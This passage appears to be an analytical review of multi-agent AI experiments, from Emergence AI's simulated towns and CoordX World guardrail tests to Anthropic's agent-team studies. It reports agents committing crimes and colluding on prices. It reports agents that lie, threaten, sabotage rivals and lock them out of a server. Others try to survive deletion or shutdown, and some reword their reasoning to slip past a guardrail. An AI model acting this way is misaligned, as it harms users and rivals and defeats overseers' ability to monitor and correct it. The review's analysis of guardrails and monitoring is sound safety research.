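The study's most interesting claim is that an agent's behaviour depends on the other agents around it. In the mixed town, Claude powered two agents, GPT-5-mini two, Grok three and Gemini three. Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model's actions were crimes in the mixed town and in its own town.

| Model | Crimes as share of actions, own town | Mixed town |
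|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

In its announcement, the company stresses the last row and warns that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three actions by Kade, an agent that ran on Claude. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had been setting fire to buildings since the fourth day, and by the tenth day it had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other crimes in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

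Kade committed no crimes in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the rate of three crimes per 4,122 actions, the expected number is 1.3, and Kade would commit none by chance about a quarter of the time. So the counts do not show that Kade's behaviour changed. The sequence of events is better evidence, because Kade acted against the agent that had burned its home, and no agent in the all-Claude town faced an arsonist. But Kade was retaliating after being provoked, which is different from learning a norm, where it would steal from bystanders because everyone else did.

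The drop in Grok's crime rate is far larger, and more encouraging. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the restraining influence of a law-abiding majority. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority". In fact two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown.) A plainer mechanism could do much of the work. Violence in the Grok town began when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor immediately hit back, and such chains of retaliation continued until the town died out. Suppose each crime provokes r further crimes on average. One initial punch then leads to a total of

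1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

crimes. If r is 0.9, the total is ten, and if nobody hits back, it is one. Moving Grok agents in among neighbours who rarely retaliate could therefore cut their crime tenfold without changing how often they start a fight.

Differences in roles also complicate the comparison. In the mixed town, Grok ran only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. In its own town it also ran Flora and Anchor, two of the roles with the most confrontational instructions. Akkil and colleagues argue that crime depends on the model, not the role, because Kade's crime rate was 0.07% with Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% with Grok in the Grok town. But Kade's neighbours also changed between the two towns. And the three Gemini agents in the mixed town behaved differently despite sharing a model, with crime rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%.

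A convincing test would keep the role and model the same, change only the neighbours, and repeat the run many times. Until someone does that, the mixed town supports only the modest conclusion that testing a model among copies of itself does not show how it will react to destructive behaviour from a neighbour, such as burning down its house.

The mixed town also produced the study's best example of useful emergence. On the twelfth day, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, relating each agent's aggression to its scientific output. Lovely made four predictions with probabilities, so that others could score them later, and cited earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. It also built a brick monument to the agents that had died. Its role included preserving the town's history, but nobody had asked the two Claude agents to build on each other's research.

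### Whether an operator could have stepped in

Crime in the mixed town levelled off after the eleventh day. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or the agents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation, given in the company's announcement, is that seven of the ten agents died at about that time. One of them was Mira, the second most prolific offender, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

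The paper and the announcement reach opposite conclusions about monitoring. The announcement describes sudden tipping points that could make monitoring and intervention too slow. The paper finds that the towns' paths had separated within the first week, and treats early warning as a realistic goal. The data better support the paper. By the third day, the classifier's raw daily counts had reached 244 for Grok, 90 for Gemini, 30 for the mixed town, 12 for GPT-5-mini and zero for Claude. These counts exaggerate crime because they include attempts and mentions. Gemini's crimes then rose at a nearly steady rate to the end, with no tipping point.

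An operator would still have needed to act fast in the Grok town, which had only a day or so left by then. In the GPT-5-mini town, falling energy would have been a better warning sign than crime. Five towns are also too few to test a forecasting rule, especially when the people proposing it already know how each town ended.

### How far to trust the results

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times but report one "representative" run of each. They say that each town's overall character was consistent and that specific numbers varied, but not how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. Small differences, such as 249 posts against 281, may therefore be noise. The gap between no crimes and 683 is much harder to attribute to chance.

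The researchers chose the cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions of the models to limit the cost of running ten agents for 15 days, and the Grok version had its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They warn that the flagship models might behave differently. The GPT-5-mini town in particular may show only that a small model could not manage the routine of earning credits and recharging.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest, because it builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. Tech Monitor reports that the company presents the study as evidence of a "need for stronger guardrails grounded in formal verification". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. In the version the paper describes, a checker between the agent and its tools blocks any call that does not meet fixed conditions.

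The proposed remedy is sensible, and the argument for it does not depend on the towns. Akkil and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that suitable prompts can draw out any behaviour a model has some chance of producing, so training alone cannot guarantee safety. But none of the five towns blocked crimes, so the study did not test the remedy. Its clearest success, the Claude town, relied on the model's training and written rules, the approach the company considers inadequate. A checker on the arson tool would not have stopped agents from falsely pleading poverty, which they did in ordinary speech. That would take a different guardrail, such as showing everyone each agent's exact balance. The prompt already gave agents a rough idea of their neighbours' credits.

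### The second season

Emergence AI planned a second season with another mixed town and stronger models from the same four companies (GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7). The season was under way by July 2026, according to JDN's interview with the company's chief executive, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). The company published results in September.

This time the researchers attacked the towns with phishing and false information, according to a Chinese news report by 杨, *AI模拟实验现失控行为*. It describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days, while Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations. After the attacks, agents gave in to social pressure, developed a language that human observers found hard to follow, and tried to hide what they were doing. When they believed people might end the experiment,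 some looked for ways to survive deletion.

In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. In the first season, the power to remove a member was one of the few ways a town could enforce its laws, but the second season shows that a liar can use that power against an innocent agent. Requiring a 70% vote protects against one bad voter, but does little when the voters all believe the same false report. 杨 gives no breakdown by model, so it is unclear whether stronger models were harder to fool, or whether the first season's Claude town would have stayed orderly under attack.

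## CoordX World: a simulated town with enforced rules

Akkil and colleagues built towns that had laws against crime but no enforcement. In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times under different rules to find out what enforcement would change. They compared two guardrails: prevention, which blocks a harmful action before it takes effect, and deterrence, which lets the action happen and punishes the agent once someone has reported and proved it.

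### Rebuilding the town

Emergence AI has not released the program that runs its towns and had not answered a request for it when the new paper was finished. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore wrote their own version, CoordX World, from the published prompts, role descriptions, constitution and logs. It has the same ten roles but 39 tools instead of more than 120, and its runs last two or three simulated days instead of 15. To fit more into each run, the researchers made agents lose energy five times as fast, so a full supply runs out in six hours. Each agent takes one turn an hour.

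All ten agents run on Grok 4.20, because the Grok town had collapsed in violence and the researchers wanted to test guardrails on the hardest case. The results are therefore a poor guide to how other models would respond to guardrails.

Every agent starved in the first two trial runs, so the researchers added paid work. For the later studies, they raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement had at least ten crimes a day. They therefore partly chose the amount of crime, and the useful results are the differences between towns with different rules.

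### How the shared record works

Both guardrails can use a shared record of everything the agents do. CoordX is a protocol for keeping such a record without a central server. Suppose an agent tries to steal credits from a neighbour:

1. The agent calls the theft tool. Its software writes the call as an entry in the record and signs it with a digital key, which proves who wrote it.
2. Every party that holds a copy of the record receives the entry, then checks the signature and whether the agent had permission to write there.
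3. Each party checks the entry against a short rulebook, called a "type". The strictest rulebook rejects every call to a crime tool.
4. If the entry passes, the town's program carries out the theft. If it fails, the attempt stays on record but has no effect in the town.
5. If a theft does go through and the victim complains, anyone with a copy can look up the signed entry and confirm what happened.

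In *CoordX Types*, Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) explain that the record identifies each rulebook by a digest, a kind of fingerprint computed from its exact text, so nobody can change the rules unnoticed after others have agreed to them. In one of their examples, several people must approve a document in a fixed order. Each approval is attached to the one before it, so a rule can check the chain to determine whose turn it is and reject an approval from anyone else. This rule restricts the parties, but it also lets companies that distrust each other sign off a document together.

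One weakness of the design is that a rule can look only at what came before an entry, because other entries may still be on their way. If two parties make conflicting entries at the same moment, both can be valid. The rulebook can label the result, for example as "spent twice", but it does not determine which entry should stand. A flat ban on theft avoids this problem, but a limit of one theft a day might not, since two agents could both use it up at once.

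### Refusing crimes in advance

The first study compared a town with no enforcement, a town that signed every action but refused none, and a town that refused every crime. Four other towns allowed crime up to a budget, and the software refused anything above it. The smallest budget matched the rate at which Australians fall victim to each type of crime, scaled to ten people over three years, with one simulated day standing for a year. The other budgets were 10, 30 and 100 times as large.

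A run counted as stable if at least five agents survived, at least one vote passed on the last day, and crime stayed within the budget.

| Rules | Crimes per run | Refused attempts per run | Stable runs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 12.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed record, no rulebook | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| All crimes refused | 0 | 29.0 | 2 |
| Budget at the Australian rate | 1.3 | 12.0 | 2 |
| Budget × 10 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 2 |
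| Budget × 30 | 12.3 | 24.7 | 2 |
| Budget × 100 | 5.3 | 0 | 1 |

Across all the studies, the strict rulebook blocked all 341 attempts at the crimes it was meant to stop, over 18 runs. This is expected, since a tool that does not run cannot cause harm, whatever the model tries to do. Signing alone did little, because nothing in that town acted on the signatures.

The budgets were meant to show how much crime would make a town unstable, but no clear threshold appeared, partly because most towns failed for reasons other than crime. Agents kept working and failed to recharge, and some died with credits left. One town with no enforcement collapsed although it had no crime, and one where the rules blocked every crime ended with three survivors.

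The definition of stability also depended on the crime budget. A town without enforcement had 33 crimes and failed the test because the researchers held it to the Australian rate. A town allowed 30 times that rate had 31 crimes and stayed within its limit. These runs are therefore very weak evidence of how much crime is tolerable. After the researchers fixed the recharging problem, only the town that refused all crimes was stable in all five runs.

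### Punishing crimes afterwards

Two versions of deterrence differed in how a victim or witness could prove a crime. In the witness version, the program decided at random whether each matching report succeeded, with probabilities set to the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action: 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for assault, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson. In the record version, every report of a real crime succeeded because the record contained a signed entry for it.

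Neither version reduced crime at first. Over five runs each, the town without enforcement had 191 crimes, the witness version 267 and the record version 260. Agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, and they reported only 16% of crimes in the witness version and 4% in the record version.

In the next study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third in both versions. With the record, 92% of reports succeeded (36 of 39), and the three that failed matched no actual crime. With witnesses, 42% succeeded (21 of 50). Most of this gap comes from the coin toss, so it shows how much certain proof would help if human clearance rates applied to agents, not how good agents are as witnesses.

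Crime was lower with the record, at 118 compared with 154 without it. The record version did better in four of the five pairs of runs, but a result at least that strong would occur about 19% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Results also varied widely between runs with identical rules, from 2 to 123 crimes across five runs of the record version in the study with the police station.

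Anchor, an agent instructed by its role description to create conflict, committed 90% of the crimes in the police-station study and 86% in the study that followed. It also received 54 of the 57 punishments in the later study. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour, or one turn. Only eight punishments were not followed by another crime, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it was instructed to create.

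Reporting also put agents at risk. In the police-station study, criminals committed 61 crimes against agents who had successfully reported them, and in the study that followed they committed 32.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the lower crime in the record version to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. Their totals imply that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for slightly more than half of the overall drop. But the other agents' crimes fell by a much larger percentage, 61% compared with 15% for Anchor.

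Punishment may not have caused the improvement. Agents in the record version read in their prompt that a reported crime "is always proven", while those in the witness version read only that it might be. In the police-station study, the nine other agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 in the witness version and 9 in the record version, yet victims and witnesses in the record version filed only 11 reports in five runs. With so little enforcement, the warning in the prompt is the likelier cause, which would mean that these agents responded to a threat much as they might to any other instruction.

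### Why crime still paid

Suppose an agent weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty it can expect. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost 210. If r is the share of crimes that someone reports and p is the chance that a report succeeds, then

expected penalty = r × p × 210

With r at 0.33, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the record (p = 1) and about 34 with witnesses (p = 0.486). Both are below 80, so crime paid. Setting the expected penalty equal to the gain gives the reporting rate at which crime stops paying:

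r = 80 / (210 × p)

The break-even reporting rate is 0.38 with the record, which gives certain proof, and 0.78 with witnesses. The town's actual rate was about five percentage points too low with the record, and it would have had to more than double with witnesses. At the same reporting rate, a penalty above 242 points with the record, or above 499 with witnesses, would in theory also have worked.

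A punch also gained 80 points, but witnesses could prove only 30% of punches. If the penalty was the same, attackers lost an average of 63 points per punch even if victims reported every one, so reporting alone could not have made punching unprofitable.

The penalty was thus slightly too small, and a larger one might have worked better on agents that care about influence. Anchor is a harder case because an agent that wants conflict for its own sake may not count the penalty as a loss, and then no value of r or p will deter it.

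### When the host cheats

In all these runs, one honest program held the record and judged the reports, which an ordinary central log could also have done. The last study therefore divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one organisation cheat. Organisation C owned Anchor and three other agents, and in half the runs it also hosted the platform.

Organisation C cheated according to a script, letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting them from the log, and filing a false report against an innocent agent every four hours. The other half of the runs had no host. Each organisation checked entries for itself, and an action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it.

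| Platform | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 32 against agents of the other two organisations and 39 against agents of its own. Agents filed 42 complaints, 15 of them from inside Organisation C, and the host upheld none. Each of the 55 false reports led to an innocent agent being punished.

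Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros in the table follow from the design. They could not predict how the agents would react to a corrupt host, though they expected victims to stop reporting or strike back. Neither happened. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent of Organisation C. The researchers conclude that agents cannot be relied on to notice a corrupt host. However, the prompt told the agents throughout that reported crimes were proven from the record. This was false under the corrupt host, but agents that believed it had good reason to keep complaining.

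The choice of cheats also favoured the shared record. Because each action needed approval from both other organisations, Organisation C could have halted its rivals' work by refusing all their legitimate actions, but it never tried this. No one attacked the protocol itself or the program that still ran the town.

The researchers were testing their own protocol and rulebook system. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, including those that stopped early. These precautions make it hard to hide bad results, but researchers can still choose tests that their own product is likely to pass. The case for checking a host remains good, because the other parties have no other way to know whether it is honest.

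### What prevention cost

The strict rulebook removed four of the 39 tools: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. It left the agents' contacts and memory alone. None of the four tools has an obvious honest use, so removing them blocked about as little legitimate behaviour as a guardrail can, unlike the ban on resale in the vegetable market.

Enforcement still had side effects. Agents wasted turns attempting actions that the software blocked. In one run with a budget, they used up their allowance of intimidation and then started punching. Limiting only the most common offence may therefore lead agents to commit a worse one.

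The researchers did not measure what honest agents lost under the enforced rules. They counted crimes, votes and work shifts, but not new laws, research or other inventions, so the study does not show whether a town without crime is also less inventive. For comparison, they cite CaMeL, a security system for single agents that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. Agents completed 77% of a set of test tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Under a stricter policy, they completed 67%.

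Prevention also does not restrict what agents say. An agent in the strict town could still insult its neighbours, lie to them or plot against one of them, because each message was a permitted call.

### Contracts and mediators

Besides banning or punishing, an institution can change what agents gain by cooperating. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such institutions on six language models, each instructed to maximise its own points.

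One of their four games is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one extra point whatever the other does.

A contract can reverse this. If both players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and its partner with 2. Two defectors give each other 2 points and still have 1 each. A player now gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

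A mediator instead offers to move for each player. It announces that it will cooperate if both players accept and defect if only one does. A player that accepts gets 2 points if the other also accepts, and it cannot be exploited if the other does not.

On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models scored 0.07 with no institution, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. Reputation was less effective than these three institutions. The models scored 0.32 when players kept changing partners but could see each new partner's recent history, and 0.23 when they could also see the histories of that partner's previous partners.

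In theory, nearly all of these institutions can support full cooperation. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that their results differ because some are easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas agents have to interpret a history. He also warns that the study tried only one or two versions of each institution, so the ranking could change.

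It did change in a more complicated setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) put 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents in a barter market for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers added saboteurs that always cheated, until there were 16 of them alongside the original 18 agents.

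| Institution | Points per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court with a filing fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

Four of the seven institutions did worse than having no institution. Contracts, the best institution in *CoopEval*, cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Each trade needed its own proposal, signature and delivery, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Using the mediator took one extra action and cost nothing, so agents used it for 58% of trades.

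Letting agents punish one another had the worst result. An agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, meaning that each agent left the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as one with no institution, and it scored 189 points against 318 in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteur arrived. More likely, agents did punish one another, which destroyed 4 points in total for every 1 spent. They may also have punished the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found, in experiments with small models, that agents who gave more to a shared pot tended to receive more punishment.

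Ng and Shen then used language models as saboteurs to attack the market that had the mediator. The most damaging attack cut honest agents' points by 13%. The saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The mediator could not repair the trust agents needed to propose a trade, even though it could guarantee the trade itself.

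Each version was run only once, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. A clumsier attack raised honest agents' points by 14%, which suggests either that the attack helped them or that scores vary by about that much between runs. The mediator was also part of the simulation and always honest, unlike the host in CoordX World.

### Where fines did work

Punishment worked better in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two agents ran rival firms and decided each round how much of two products to make. Left alone, they often divided the market, with each firm taking one product and facing little competition. By the paper's measure, this collusion was severe in 50% of 90 runs. A ban written into the prompt reduced that only to 44%, and average collusion got worse for one model, GPT-5 Mini. A monitor that issued warnings, then escalating fines, then suspensions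 reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

The researchers state the condition for deterrence as p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. This is the same calculation as in CoordX World, except that it omits the reporting rate because the monitor watched the market itself and did not depend on victims' reports. The fines were also large, starting at 35% of a round's profit and rising to 100%. Most importantly, these agents aimed for profit, which the fines directly reduced. Grok 4 Fast was among the models that colluded less, so Anchor's lack of response to punishment probably had more to do with its role than with a general trait of Grok models.

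The result needs some caution because the monitor fined firms for concentration and specialisation, the same two measures used to score collusion. Agents could in principle have learned to avoid those signs and kept prices high in another way. Total profits fell by 16%, which fits a real drop in collusion, although the fines may account for part of the fall.

Contracts and mediators leave agents freer than bans do, since an agent can decline to use them. But they help any group whose members would gain by keeping a promise, even if the promise hurts others. Tewolde makes this point about collusion. In the vegetable market, for example, a contract that charged any restaurant for outbidding the rest would hold the buyers' ring together and keep down the prices farms receive.

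## Anthropic's experiments with teams of agents on shared work

Software work is a better test of the value of giving agents freedom than the simulated towns and barter markets, which produced nothing that anyone outside them needed. People want the results of software work and can count them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that looked for security flaws, built games and competed for control of a server. Every agent in these experiments ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

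### Free search and assigned search

Forty-five agents received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could choose where to search. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided which reported flaws were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched alone, each in an area the researchers assigned.

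The figures below are for agents running on Claude Mythos Preview. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of cost.

| | Free agents with a forum | Agents with assigned areas |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 102,000 | 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | About 200,000 | 310,000 |

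The free agents were about one and a half times as efficient as the assigned agents at finding flaws in the core code, and Anthropic calls the two methods comparable. Counting all flaws makes the free agents look three times as efficient, but about half of the flaws they found were outside the core directories, where the assigned agents had not been looking.

That correction may be too harsh, because it counts all of the free agents' tokens but only half of the flaws they found. If half of their tokens also went on code outside the core, each core flaw still took only about 102,000 tokens to find. But the code outside the core may contain flaws that are easier to find, and its owners may care less about them.

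Anthropic also describes the methods as largely complementary, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the assigned agents found. The assigned agents added only nine flaws to the free agents' total, using about 720,000 tokens for each added flaw. The free agents kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with another 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 64 more, unless undiscovered flaws had begun to run out.

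The free agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, a useful emergent division of labour that nobody had assigned. It is hard to say how much this specialisation contributed, because the free agents, unlike the other group, could also choose where to search, talk to one another and check one another's work. A third group, free to search anywhere but without a forum, would have shown whether the gain came from freedom of action or from contact with other agents. The model also mattered a great deal, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents working in the same way found only 41 flaws.

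Anderson accepts that the two methods find similar numbers of flaws per token, but expects coordination to matter more in a real attack. An agent working alone can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attacker may need to combine several flaws before the defenders respond. Agents working together can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for. The freedom that helps a team find and fix flaws could therefore help a team of attackers even more.

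### Job titles and real authority

The agents searching for flaws hardly depended on one another, since a flaw that one agent missed did not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic therefore tried a task with more dependencies. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an open-world fantasy game, played as text in a web browser. The agents had a forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent opened a "pull request", a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

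The researchers tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form (such as programming, art and play-testing), and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling controls and a pace that was too fast or too slow for a human player.

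The model made a large difference to how the agents worked, but not to the quality of the games. In the 80-agent teams, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Many of the requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because they avoided editing one another's files.

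Anthropic measured this separation with a code-sharing score. If p is the share of a file that an agent wrote, its description of the score amounts to

S = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

where the sums run over all the files the agent worked on. An agent that wrote every line of its own files scores 0. Two agents that each wrote half of every file score 0.5, and an agent that made only small changes to other agents' files scores close to 1. A token gesture of teamwork hardly counts, since an agent that wrote one whole file and a tenth of another scores just 0.08. Only teams running on Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, combined a relatively high score with a high rate of merging.

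Hierarchy may still be useful. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an essay for engineers who build multi-agent systems, points out that the chief executive was only a role described in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget, no official list of tasks, and no way to refer an unclear question to a person.

In other tests, giving a lead agent real authority brought no consistent advantage. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a lead agent could create subordinates, give them instructions and delete them. This arrangement got the highest score, 93.3%, on a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that when Anthropic repeated the test with a newer model, the highest score, 93.6%, went to a ten-agent team whose members all had the same tools.

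One strict form of hierarchy did worse. Its lead agent created new subordinates for each part of the task and had to wait for all of them to finish before continuing. At any given level of accuracy, at least one of the looser arrangements was both faster and cheaper. Anthropic suggests that the new subordinates wasted tokens because each had to learn the background again, which would mean that the limit on memory directly added to the cost.

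Working together also added overhead that no arrangement removed. In a test of rebuilding existing programs, a five-agent team running on Mythos 5 reached a 60% score 3.2 times as fast as one agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports speed-ups of 2.2 times with Opus 5 and 2 times with Fable 5.1. Five agents that divided the work perfectly would be five times as fast. All these teams used more tokens than a single agent. On the easier online questions, a ten-agent team was typically slower than one agent.

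### Many copies of one model

Agents that share a model and a prompt differ only in what they have seen since they started. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) called "mvp-game-loop". Even if the other 12 all chose different names, the group's variety, measured by Simpson's index, was lower than that of three equally common names. The matching names are probably not emergent, since each agent might well have chosen the same name alone. This result resembles the naming games in which agents matched from the start because they shared a preference.

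This sameness limits what can emerge, because a division of labour needs agents that do different things. When Anthropic asked each agent in a team to build its own impressive project, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

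The agents searching for flaws specialised even though they had the same model and prompt, so identical agents don't always behave alike. One likely reason is that the deciding agent accepted only new flaws, so agents gained nothing by copying each other. Such a rule restricts agents but increases variety. An operator could also increase variety by using several models, as the most varied of the Emergence World towns did.

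Identical choices are more dangerous when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no way to coordinate. They started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

A cap on each agent's requests would have hindered the agents very little, since a job needs only one successful request. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends building such caps into the system instead of relying on the agents' restraint. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says this depends on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

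Sameness also changes the risk from ordinary mistakes. Suppose each of n agents makes a certain mistake with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly their mistakes go together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The variance in the number of agents that make the mistake is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

With 30 agents and p = 0.1, an average of three agents fail whatever the value of ρ. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 1.6, so more than eight failures at once would be very rare. If the agents are identical, the standard deviation is 9, because all 30 fail together one time in ten and otherwise none do. Adding more copies of the same agent doesn't protect against this. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

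Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. But it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Prices with and without a private channel

Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of sellers who compete on price. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Buyers choose the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to slightly undercut the others until the price falls to cost.

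Sellers that meet repeatedly can avoid this, and textbook theory gives the condition. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of Π each round. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost all of Π once, then earns nothing because the others cut their prices to cost. If a seller values the next round's profit at a fraction δ of this round's, keeping the high price pays when

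(Π / n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers need δ to be at least 0.67 and eight need about 0.88, so collusion is harder in larger groups. As in the vegetable market, the sellers need to see one another's prices but do not have to talk.

When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

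Anthropic counts the second result as collusion too, but identical prices do not prove it, because perfect competition would also drive every price to the wholesale cost of 10. A common price that stayed well above 10 would point to collusion, but Anthropic does not report the price. The experiment with the private channel is much stronger evidence, because the agents put their agreement in writing. Nobody lost money in either version, since these agents, unlike those in Anthropic's trading experiments, were not trading for real owners.

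Banning private messages would at least remove the easiest way to collude. Hiding the listings board would go further, but buyers need it to compare prices. Changing how the agents are trained may work better. Anderson describes Vending-Bench Arena, in which Claude agents running competing vending-machine businesses lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, but agents without the training may be easier to exploit.

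### Three agents with incompatible orders

The most serious failures came when agents had incompatible orders. Three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, with up to four hours per run.

Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

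- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the server.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on how to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, or about 118 of 120. In many of the successful runs, agents removed their harmful programs and left messages in the shared code apologising, explaining the conflict and asking for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

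The truce rate overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 agents behaved, because Anthropic counted as truces some runs in which an agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. On a real server, customers could have lost service in the meantime. One Mythos Preview agent compared the harm of shutting out "real colleagues" with the harm of an endless fight that made the service unusable.

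*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* warns against using these figures to estimate how often agents will fight at work. The researchers wrote the conflicting orders and gave every agent full administrator rights, and an operator would rarely do both. The essay recommends withholding such rights and letting the system stop and return the decision to a person when instructions conflict. Those guardrails would have prevented most of the damage while still allowing the agents to negotiate, since they needed only a place to leave messages.

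Conflict can also start without incompatible orders. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a case from its monitoring of Mythos 5. A fault had placed several agents in the same folder while they were solving mathematics problems, and they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a guardrail was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, and changed their vocabulary to get past it. Anthropic found only one such case and calls the behaviour very rare. Giving each agent its own folder would have prevented the conflict.

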